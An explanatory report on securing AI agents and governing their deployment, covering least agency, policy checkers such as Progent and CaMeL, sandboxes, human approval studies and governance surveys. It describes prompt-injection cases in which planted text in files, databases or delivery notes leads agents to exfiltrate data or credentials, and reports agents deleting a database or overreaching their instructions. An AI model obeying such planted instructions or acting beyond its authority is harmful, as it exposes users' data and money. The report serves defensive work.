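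The distinction between least privilege and least agency matters because an agent can do harm with access it needs. OWASP's (2025) announcement of its agentic list describes agents that used legitimate tools destructively. Least privilege would have left those tools in place if the task required them. Least agency also limits how far the agent can go with them before a person or another program checks its actions.

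Some tasks don't need an agent. To answer "Where is my order 4417?", ordinary code could extract the number, query the database and have the model write only the reply. That version couldn't handle "the blue one I bought for my sister", but the model would have no tools to misuse.

### Fewer tools, narrower tools, smaller keys

The easiest control is to disconnect every function the task doesn't use. If the shop later decides that its assistant should refund late deliveries, the developer can write a function that takes only an order number, so the model can't choose the amount or the recipient as it could with a general refund function. The host's code then looks up the delivery charge, confirms that the parcel was late and checks that nobody has already refunded the charge.

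Restricting the inputs a tool accepts can matter as much as removing tools. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a language model picks the tools a task needs and the host removes the rest. This defence stopped fewer attacks than their own design and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only allow or remove a whole tool. For example, an assistant that needed to email one colleague could email anyone.

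Open-ended tools are the hardest to restrict. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a Python set-up script. Permission to run the command also covers any code in the script.

Credentials can also limit what an agent can do. The shop's host could exchange each customer's login for a credential that expires after 15 minutes and covers only that customer's orders. The database would then reject any request from the model for someone else's order. An agent should never have more rights than its user, and it shouldn't get all of the user's rights by default, as Kiro reportedly did, because the task often needs far fewer.

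An agent can also work without holding the real credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code saves work to GitHub. The agent has a limited credential that only works with an intermediary program. The program checks that the agent is writing to the right branch of the project, then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request. An attacker who took over the agent would therefore not find the GitHub token there.

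Credentials alone can't enforce every rule. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack. The token is safe when an agent uses it to post a meeting summary, but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The token grants the same rights in both cases, so the system also has to check each action against what the agent has already done.

### Checking every call against a policy

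Shi and colleagues' design, Progent, puts a checker between the agent and its tools. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. A customer asks about order 4417. A language model writes a policy that allows one call, a lookup of order 4417.
2. The checker, which is ordinary code, compares each tool call with the policy and refuses anything that no rule allows.
3. The lookup returns a parcel number. The policy-writing model proposes a new rule allowing a query to the courier about that parcel.
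4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, tests whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. It does, so the change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that every call it allows was already allowed. A hidden instruction in a delivery note might fool the policy-writing model into proposing a refund rule, but the solver would detect the expansion.

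Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as much legitimate work with Progent as without it.

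In those runs, the system approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the main results, which reflect how well the policy-writing model chose its rules. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so reviewing them added little work.

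Progent can permit harmful calls. Most of its remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that attacks on an agent's written answers are outside Progent's scope. Progent would not block a false promise like the one Air Canada's chatbot made, because it requires no tool call.

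### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. That model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted material such as a delivery note. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can enforce rules about where it may go.

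The program would look up order 4417, have the second model summarise the result and return the summary. An instruction in the delivery note to issue a refund would reach only the second model. It could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a refund to the program, which the first model would already have written.

This protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included it in a request to the third agent, which trusts the coordinator's requests as it would a user's and sent the email.

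The paper's remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. In the paper's tests of five models on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

CaMeL reduced task completion much more than Progent did. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. This is partly because the first model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. The researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

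| Design and test | Attacks succeeding without it | Attacks succeeding with it | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on each agent, five-model average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL, five-model average | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points lower on AssetOpsBench |

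The rows come from different models and attacks, so they aren't a basis for ranking the two designs. The best models also left little room for improvement, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. CaMeL still lowered those two models' AssetOpsBench scores by an average of 13.4 points.

On this benchmark alone, CaMeL's benefits with a strong model look too small to justify its drawbacks, but the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. CaMeL's structural guarantee is therefore more valuable for an application that strangers can attack repeatedly.

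Both designs start from the user's request, so they offer less protection when a harmful request comes from the user. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt with instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The shop's customers are also its assistant's users, so a dishonest customer's refund request would count as trusted, and the payment system's own rules would have to block it.

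### A standard place for the checks

Developers can write such checks into each application, but then a security team has to look for them in every codebase. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines a common connection between an agent and a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, that judges the agent's actions. According to Business Wire, two people from the agent-security company Zenity coordinate the project, and no company owns the specification. The specification became public in May 2026, and OWASP announced its donation to the GenAI Security Project in September.

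Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard requires the host to consult the Guardian at certain points in an agent's work, including the user's message, each tool request, each tool result and the agent's reply. The Guardian can respond with allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. Before a refund, for example, it could deny the request, reduce the amount or ask a person. The host also keeps a chained record of each session, so altering an earlier entry would break the chain.

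Everything outside the mandatory core is optional, including monitoring, a live list of the agent's components, digital signatures and labels showing where data came from. CaMeL-style rules depend on those labels. Pillar Security, which took part in the working group, says a simple deployment can use only the core.

Neither the specification nor OWASP's announcement reports a test of how the Agent Control Standard (ACS) affects attacks or useful work. An early roadmap defers a sample Guardian to version 1 and an agent that supports denying and modifying actions to version 3. Even a thorough test would mostly measure a company's own rules, since a Guardian that allowed every refund could presumably still meet the standard. By itself, ACS can at most ensure that the check happens, and in the same place, whichever framework the developer chose.

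Microsoft has published a different specification with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. It has eight checkpoints and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. Its tests confirm that versions in different programming languages reach the same verdict on the same input, but they don't measure how many attacks the rules stop.

### Isolating the agent

Policies for individual tool calls are hard to write when a coding agent may run thousands of different commands. The designer can instead put the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses any command can use.

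Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and denies network access by default. Anthropic says both limits are necessary. With open network access, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits it could alter the system to regain network access. In this sandbox, the PocketOS agent might still have found the token, but it would have needed permission to contact Railway.

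Anthropic's documentation warns that this sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine isolates those as well.

Data can also leak through an approved address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact the company's servers. An outside researcher found that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox let the data through because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks whose credential accompanies each request, and advises treating an approved address as permission to use every function there. Mandiant's testers had exploited the same weakness when a company's assistant copied code to GitHub.

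### What reviewers see and how often they agree

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command, file change or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so that figure doesn't show that users approved too much. Anthropic argues that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows, which is known as approval fatigue. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

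Some users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files, and some reports involved both problems.

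Better information helps people review an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor report.csv, which it had built from the raw invoices, but nothing in the request showed that this would break the restriction.

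| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

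Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step only reorganised that information and might have had no effect. The estimated change was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. They also knew they were reviewing, and saw far more violations than an employee normally would.

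In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues used the software behind the display to block actions automatically. On a small open model, the number of malicious runs in which forbidden actions went through fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. But the software needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When the record was incomplete, the software missed more violations and blocked more legitimate work.

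### Do fewer requests make people more careful?

Yan tested this indirectly with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that went too far. The second group approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the first group, so seeing fewer requests did not appear to make people more careful.

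People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. Their rules reduced the average number of requests to 10.9 but let more overreach through than either of the other methods.

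Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, and users may welcome help they didn't ask for. The sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, too short to show what happens after months of clicking "allow", so the experiment doesn't disprove approval fatigue. It does suggest that people approve a lot of overreach before fatigue sets in.

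### Which actions should a person approve?

One reason to require fewer approvals is the time they take. Suppose the shop's assistant makes 1,000 order lookups and 20 refunds a day. The median review time for the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds. At that rate, reviewing everything would take more than nine hours, while reviewing only the refunds would take eleven minutes.

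Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks an agent's riskier actions in the user's place. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decisions, or tool results, which might contain hidden instructions. After the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system asks the user. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan.

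In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' normal work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

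Other coding agents use similar checkers but give them different information. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the checker in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool results and can look things up without changing anything. That should help it confirm which job a user meant by "cancel my job", but it exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

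The miss rate is the main argument for having a person review every consequential action. An employee can't stop a deletion that the software approved without asking. Anthropic itself says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But as the invoice example shows, a designer can't always tell from the type of action whether it will be consequential. Most lists of safe actions, for instance, would include sending a file to an approved auditor.

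The two positions conflict less when ordinary code makes the decisions it can. A refund above the delivery charge is never right, so the shop's host can refuse it automatically. An order lookup changes nothing and needs no approval. People then review only the actions that would be hard to undo and depend on judgement, such as a refund for a parcel that arrived damaged. The evidence supports this division mainly as a way to save time and give reviewers less to miss. None of these studies varied the number of requests alone, so it remains unproven that reviewers become more careful when they see fewer.

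Approval also offers little protection when reviewers don't understand the request. Anthropic relied on approval for Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read commands. It built Cowork around a virtual machine because office workers often can't.

For their study *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' permission decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend showing whether an action can be reversed, and warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing rule, because the user may just have been tired of being asked.

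### Keeping a way back

Some harmful actions will still get through, so the agent's credentials shouldn't be able to delete the backups. The PocketOS agent, for instance, couldn't reach Railway's off-site copy. Backups also have to be recent, or the owner will lose the latest records.

An agent that can't delete a file can still ruin it by overwriting it with something useless. Claude Cowork, for example, can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. To recover an overwritten file, the owner needs earlier versions stored where the agent can't change them.

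Delaying emails and payments can leave time to cancel them, whereas a backup can't recall them once they are sent. If the shop's payment system holds every refund until the end of the day, an employee can stop a mistaken one before any money leaves the account.

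## What does weak governance consist of, and how common is it?

Governance means assigning named people to the jobs that backups, spending caps and narrow tools depend on. At the online shop, these jobs include choosing the spending cap, deciding who may raise it, and revoking the assistant's key when the shop stops using it.

An outsider can check whether someone performs a particular duty more easily than they can judge whether a company "takes AI governance seriously". Seven duties matter most for the failures described so far.

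| Duty | How to check it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Ask who is responsible for the assistant, and whether that person knows | The developer changes teams, and invoices go to a mailbox nobody opens |
| Approval before deployment | Find the record of who reviewed its tools, data and limits | A refund function goes live because it came with the package |
| Access rules | Compare what its credentials allow with what its task needs | A token made for managing domains deletes a live database, as at PocketOS |
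| Logs that someone reads | Ask the reader what they last found and did about it | A thief uses METR's credit for weeks |
| Authority to shut it down | Ask whoever is on duty to switch it off | Staff watch a runaway agent while they look for a manager |
| An incident procedure | Rehearse the theft of a key | Staff revoke the wrong key while the charges continue |
| Retirement | Try the old key | A key from 2018, for a project nobody used, runs up $19,522 |

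Keeping logs is not enough; someone has to check them for signs of misuse. Google's logs recorded the attacker's test calls in the two days before the attack on the Brazilian tyre shop. A call to Gemini from a key meant for maps was a clear warning.

The authority to stop an agent matters most when the agent runs up costs quickly. The ledger agent cost more than $830 a minute, so ten minutes spent finding a manager would have cost over $8,300. A circuit breaker acts sooner, but a person still has to decide when it is safe to restart the agent. An incident procedure settles similar questions in advance, such as who has the authority to revoke a stolen key when doing so also stops every application that shares it.

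### Shadow AI and agents without owners

Shadow AI is AI that people in an organisation use without its approval or knowledge. An employee might paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, or use a company card to buy an API key and build a small assistant. The security team can't revoke a key it doesn't know about or check what the assistant can access. Lawyers likewise can't preserve evidence in a system they don't know exists.

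An agent can also start with full approval and lose its owner later. Suppose an employee builds an agent that emails the shop's suppliers every night, then leaves. The shop closes the employee's login, but the agent has its own key and keeps running. Its warnings go to a closed mailbox, and its permissions stay the same even if its task changes. If the former employee kept a copy of the key, they can still use it.

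If the agent instead ran under the employee's own login, the shop would have a reason to keep that account open after the employee left, because closing it would stop the supplier emails. Giving the agent a separate identity, linked to a current employee, avoids both problems if the shop reassigns the agent whenever that employee leaves.

### IBM's figures and their denominators

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviewed 3,470 people at those organisations. IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. IBM (2026) repeated the study with 602 organisations breached in the following twelve months.

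| Finding | 2025 | 2026 | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a breach involving their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% | All organisations studied |
| Lacked proper access controls on AI | 97% | 92% | Those with such a breach |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% | All organisations studied |
| Required strict approval before deployment | 45% | 38% | In 2025, those with a finished policy |
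| Regularly checked for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | In 2025, those with a finished policy |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% | All organisations studied |

The 97% is a share of the 78 organisations whose own AI was breached, not of all companies. It represents about 76 organisations, or roughly an eighth of the sample. Similarly, the 45% with strict approval is a share of the 37% of the 600 organisations that had a finished policy. That is about 100 organisations, or 17% of the sample.

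The 63% includes organisations that were still writing a policy. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share with no policy at all fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, while the share with one in development rose from 22% to 33%. So more of the 2026 sample had started on a policy, but fewer had finished one. The 2025 report also states that 87% had no policies or processes to reduce AI risk, but does not explain why this differs from the 63%.

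ComplexDiscovery reports that five of the six governance measures covered in both editions became less common, including strict approval. That conclusion depends on the denominator, which its article doesn't specify for 2026. If the 38% for strict approval is again a share of organisations with a finished policy, about 73 organisations required it, down from 100. If it is a share of the whole sample, the number more than doubled, to about 229.

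The 97% figure also doesn't show that missing access controls led to the breaches, because the 2025 report doesn't give the number of other organisations that lacked them. The 2026 figures allow a rough comparison. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which is about 241 of the 602. About 126 had a breach of their own AI, and only about ten of those had proper controls. That gives a breach rate of 4% for organisations with controls and 32% for those without.

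This comparison assumes that both questions covered the same controls, which may not be true. People whose AI has just been breached are also unlikely to describe its access controls as proper. Still, a gap this large is a better argument for access rules than the 97% figure alone.

IBM also asked about non-human identities, the accounts and keys that software uses to log in. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 46% of organisations secured these identities in their AI work. Of those, 55% managed them from creation to removal, or about 25% of the whole sample. The other three quarters would be more likely to leave a departed employee's agent running, though IBM didn't count such agents.

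### What a sponsored survey can show

IBM sells products for managing identities, encrypting data and automating security, all of which the report associates with cheaper breaches. Still, interviews at 600 breached organisations are good evidence that these gaps exist in many companies, and the report describes its limits. Ponemon did not draw a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It also didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part were different, and it believes its sample leans towards those with mature security programmes.

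Each edition of the study uses a different set of organisations, so the rise in shadow AI incidents from 20% to 43% doesn't mean the same companies got worse. Some of the rise could come from companies getting better at recognising shadow AI. And because every organisation in the study had been breached, the data can't show how often good governance prevents a breach.

The cost figures need even more care. In 2025, IBM associated AI governance policies with breaches that cost $147,097 less than average. It also associated quantum security tools with a reduction of $196,951, although no attacker is known to have used a quantum computer to break a company's encryption. The lower costs are more likely because companies that buy such tools early also have larger security teams and better defences in general.

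The savings have the same problem. The 2025 report lists 21 factors associated with lower breach costs, and their savings add up to about $3.77 million. If each factor independently caused its saving, a company that adopted all 21 would reduce the cost of an average breach from $4.44 million to about $670,000. IBM looked at each factor in isolation, so the same well-run companies can account for many of the savings.

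The added cost of shadow AI also depends on the comparison. Breaches involving it averaged $4.63 million in 2025, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. The report's more prominent figure of $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none.

### What two governments found

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department, DSIT, covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It included businesses whether or not they had been breached, and weighted their answers to represent UK businesses. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices for managing AI's risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

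The 24% probably understates how many businesses currently using AI have such practices, because the group includes businesses that haven't adopted it yet. The survey didn't distinguish technical limits from written guidance for staff. For incidents of any kind, 39% of all businesses had assigned roles to individuals and 25% had a formal response plan.

DSIT's cost figures show how unusual IBM's sample is. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and even the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. The two studies are compatible, because DSIT counts phishing attempts that did no damage, while IBM studied breaches that exposed between about 3,000 and 114,000 records. But IBM's average is a poor estimate of a small shop's likely loss.

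In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined some of the largest of these institutions. APRA (2026) reported that all were adopting AI and most recognised that existing rules applied to it, but "few have operationalised governance in practice". Monitoring after deployment and arrangements for retiring systems were weak. Institutions had not yet adapted access management to AI agents, and many boards relied on suppliers' presentations without examining the main risks.

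Staff also used the firms' own AI tools outside approved controls, so approving a tool doesn't by itself end unsupervised use. In many cases, firms had no technical restrictions to prevent misuse and relied on written policies or on detecting it afterwards.

APRA gave no counts, and a hand-picked group of large firms can't represent the whole economy. But these firms have regulators and compliance departments that most companies lack, so ordinary companies probably don't do much better.

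### What standards and laws ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has four functions. Govern includes rules for retiring systems safely. Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers deciding which risks to treat, responding to incidents and switching off a system that behaves outside its intended use. For the shop, Map would mean writing down that the assistant answers delivery questions, which would make the refund function look out of place.

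ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation must assess its risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, choose controls and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. A certificate covers the management system only in the part of the business that the organisation put forward, and does not certify that a particular assistant is safe.

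The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties depend on what a system is used for. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
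- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it appears to pose a serious risk
- report serious incidents.

Providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but a private company that deploys a recruitment tool generally doesn't have to.

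These duties don't apply yet. According to ComplexDiscovery, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Registration covers the same high-risk systems, so it should follow the same timetable in practice.

The shop's parcel assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, but one rule may already apply to it. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A shop that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name can count as a provider as well as a deployer. The Act wouldn't require the shop to cap the assistant's spending or revoke its key when the assistant is retired.

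### Guidance written for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May, deals more directly with agents. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, start with low-risk tasks, and strictly limit agents' privileges. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

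In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". According to advice published on the British site New Business, an organisation should establish who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before connecting it to real systems or data. The advice adds that the people in these roles should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". An employee who expects blame for halting a profitable service may hesitate to do so, even with formal authority.

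Singapore launched its own guidance in January, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the world's first governance framework specifically for AI agents. It has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The government agency IMDA published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May. According to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, the framework recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need, and preparing a way to take them offline if they malfunction. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a supervising agent or user. In the supplier agent's case, the shop could use that link to find someone able to take over the agent or switch it off.

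### Does governance only produce documents?

A sceptic could accept all these duties and still doubt that formal governance changes what a system can do. A policy against unapproved refunds doesn't remove the system's ability to issue them, and certification doesn't limit how long a loop runs. Paperwork also takes time that could be spent setting a spending cap.

Findings from APRA and IBM support the sceptic. APRA found that its large, closely regulated firms had policies where they needed technical restrictions, and in IBM's 2025 figures, more than half of the organisations with a finished policy had no strict approval process. Paperwork may even increase shadow AI, because some employees will buy their own API key if approval takes three months.

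But technical controls depend on someone whose duty is to configure and apply them. This was true of OpenAI's hard spending limit, Railway's narrower tokens and Amazon's usual second approval, all of which were available.

The sceptic's objection therefore applies to policies that only produce a document, but not to duties that lead someone to change a setting or revoke a key. It is still uncertain how much even these duties reduce losses, because neither IBM nor APRA followed similar organisations over time to compare those that introduced them with those that didn't.

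A small business can get most of the benefit without a formal management system. It could write a single page that names the owner and a deputy and lists the spending cap, the permitted tools, the shutdown steps and a review date. It could then time how long the deputy takes to switch the assistant off while the owner is on holiday.

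## Why is an inventory of AI systems treated as the first step?

A one-page record helps only with the application it describes. An AI inventory is an up-to-date collection of these records for the AI systems an organisation runs. Without one, the online shop could cap its delivery assistant's spending and still lose money through the supplier agent that a former employee left running.

An inventory comes first because people can't apply a limit, permission, patch or shutdown order to a system they don't know about. If a researcher finds a flaw in the shop's payment package, an inventory lets the shop look up which applications contain the package instead of searching all its code or waiting for something to go wrong.

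### Who calls it a prerequisite?

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes 18 security controls. Control 1 is an inventory of an organisation's devices, and Control 2 is an inventory of its software. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) describes the controls as prioritised and applies them to agents that plan and call tools. In July, CIS (2026) also published a three-part AI workbook. Its first part covers asset visibility and governance.

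Astrix Security, a vendor that helped write the CIS guides, argues in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that "you cannot lock down things you don't know exist." It advises starting with Controls 1 and 2 and listing models, agents, Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and servers, and credentials. Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials, so it has a commercial interest in putting the inventory first.

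The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and has no product to sell, takes a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), calls a complete inventory "an important first step" towards meeting the government's AI requirements.

Other sources recommend an inventory without treating it as the first step. GOVERN 1.6, part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, calls for organisations to have a way to inventory their AI systems, with resources that match their risk priorities. In the accompanying Playbook, NIST suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory. It prefers an inventory of every system, because a partial one may be less valuable, but accepts high-risk systems as a minimum. NIST is now revising the framework.

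OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) is for executives and lawyers as well as security teams. It lists the AI asset inventory third, after adversarial risk and threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system). According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the inventory should cover internal and external tools, their owners and the sensitivity of their data. The checklist also recommends a process for adding and removing tools.

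A model inventory is also only a recommendation in OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption. The 2026 entry, with its new focus on cost asymmetry, may not keep this advice.

| Source | Place of the inventory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astrix Security | The starting point | Prerequisite |
| GAO, on the IRS | "An important first step" | Prerequisite for full oversight |
| CIS Controls | Controls 1 and 2 of 18 | First in order |
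| NIST, GOVERN 1.6 | One of several governance outcomes | Recommended |
| OWASP checklist | Third item | Recommended |
| OWASP, LLM10:2025 | Measure 14 of 15 | Recommended |

### A record for the shop's assistant

NIST says an inventory can include incident response plans, links to source code and contact details. A complete record for the delivery assistant could still fit on a page.

| Field | Entry |
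|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about existing orders |
| Owner | Ruth Barlow, customer service manager |
| Deputy | Imran Shah, web developer, who may shut it down without asking |
| Model and version | Claude Sonnet 4.6, rented from Anthropic |
| Tools | Order lookup and courier lookup; no refunds |
| Credentials | Model key "delivery-live", ending 7Q2d, used by nothing else; read-only database login, limited to one customer's orders at a time |
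| Data | Names, addresses and order histories; no card details; no files stored with the provider |
| Normal use | About 1,000 questions a day, costing about $7 |
| Spending limit | 20,000 tokens per conversation, set in the host; $500 a month, set with the provider |
| Shutdown method | Disable "delivery-live" in the provider's console; the chat window then shows the shop's phone number |
| Last shutdown test | 12 October 2026; took four minutes |
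| Next review | 1 February 2027, or sooner if the model, tools, data or owner change |

The record contains the key's label and last four characters, but never the key itself. A list of every agent's tools and access would still help an intruder, so the shop should restrict who can read it.

Suppose a stranger emails the shop on a Saturday evening to report a key ending in 7Q2d in some public code. Barlow is on holiday, so Shah handles it:

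1. Shah searches the inventory for "7Q2d" and finds one match, the delivery assistant.
2. According to the record, nothing else uses the key, so disabling it will stop only the assistant.
3. Shah disables the key, and customers see the phone number.
4. The provider's usage page shows $180 for the day. Normal use is about $7, so the thief probably spent about $173. The monthly cap would eventually have stopped the spending.
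5. The key doesn't open the order database, and the record lists no files stored with the provider. Shah checks that nobody has uploaded any since the last review.
6. Shah creates a new key, restarts the assistant and updates the record.

The inventory doesn't prevent the theft, but without the record, Shah would have to find out whose key it was and what else depended on it. If that took three hours of phone calls, an account with no cap would run up about $10,500 in charges at the South Korean startup's rate of about $3,500 an hour.

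### Finding systems nobody listed

An organisation that starts an inventory has to find the systems it already runs, including shadow AI. Each search method leaves out different systems.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Provider accounts that the organisation pays for | Free accounts, free credit, and AI included in the price of another product |
| Network logs | Connections from office machines to AI providers | Home computers, and calls that a supplier's servers make |
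| Identity systems | AI services that staff enter with a company login, and access they have granted to agents | Private accounts, and API keys that work without a login |
| Code scans | Keys, AI packages and tool connections in the company's code | Agents built on a website without code, and code stored elsewhere |
| Staff reports | The purpose, the owner, and uses that leave no technical trace | Anything people forget, hide or don't recognise as AI |

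Billing records are a good place for a small business to start, because one person can read a year's card statements in an afternoon. They show that the business pays a provider but not which application uses the account, so someone still has to ask. This search would have missed METR's stolen credit, since METR wasn't paying for the tokens.

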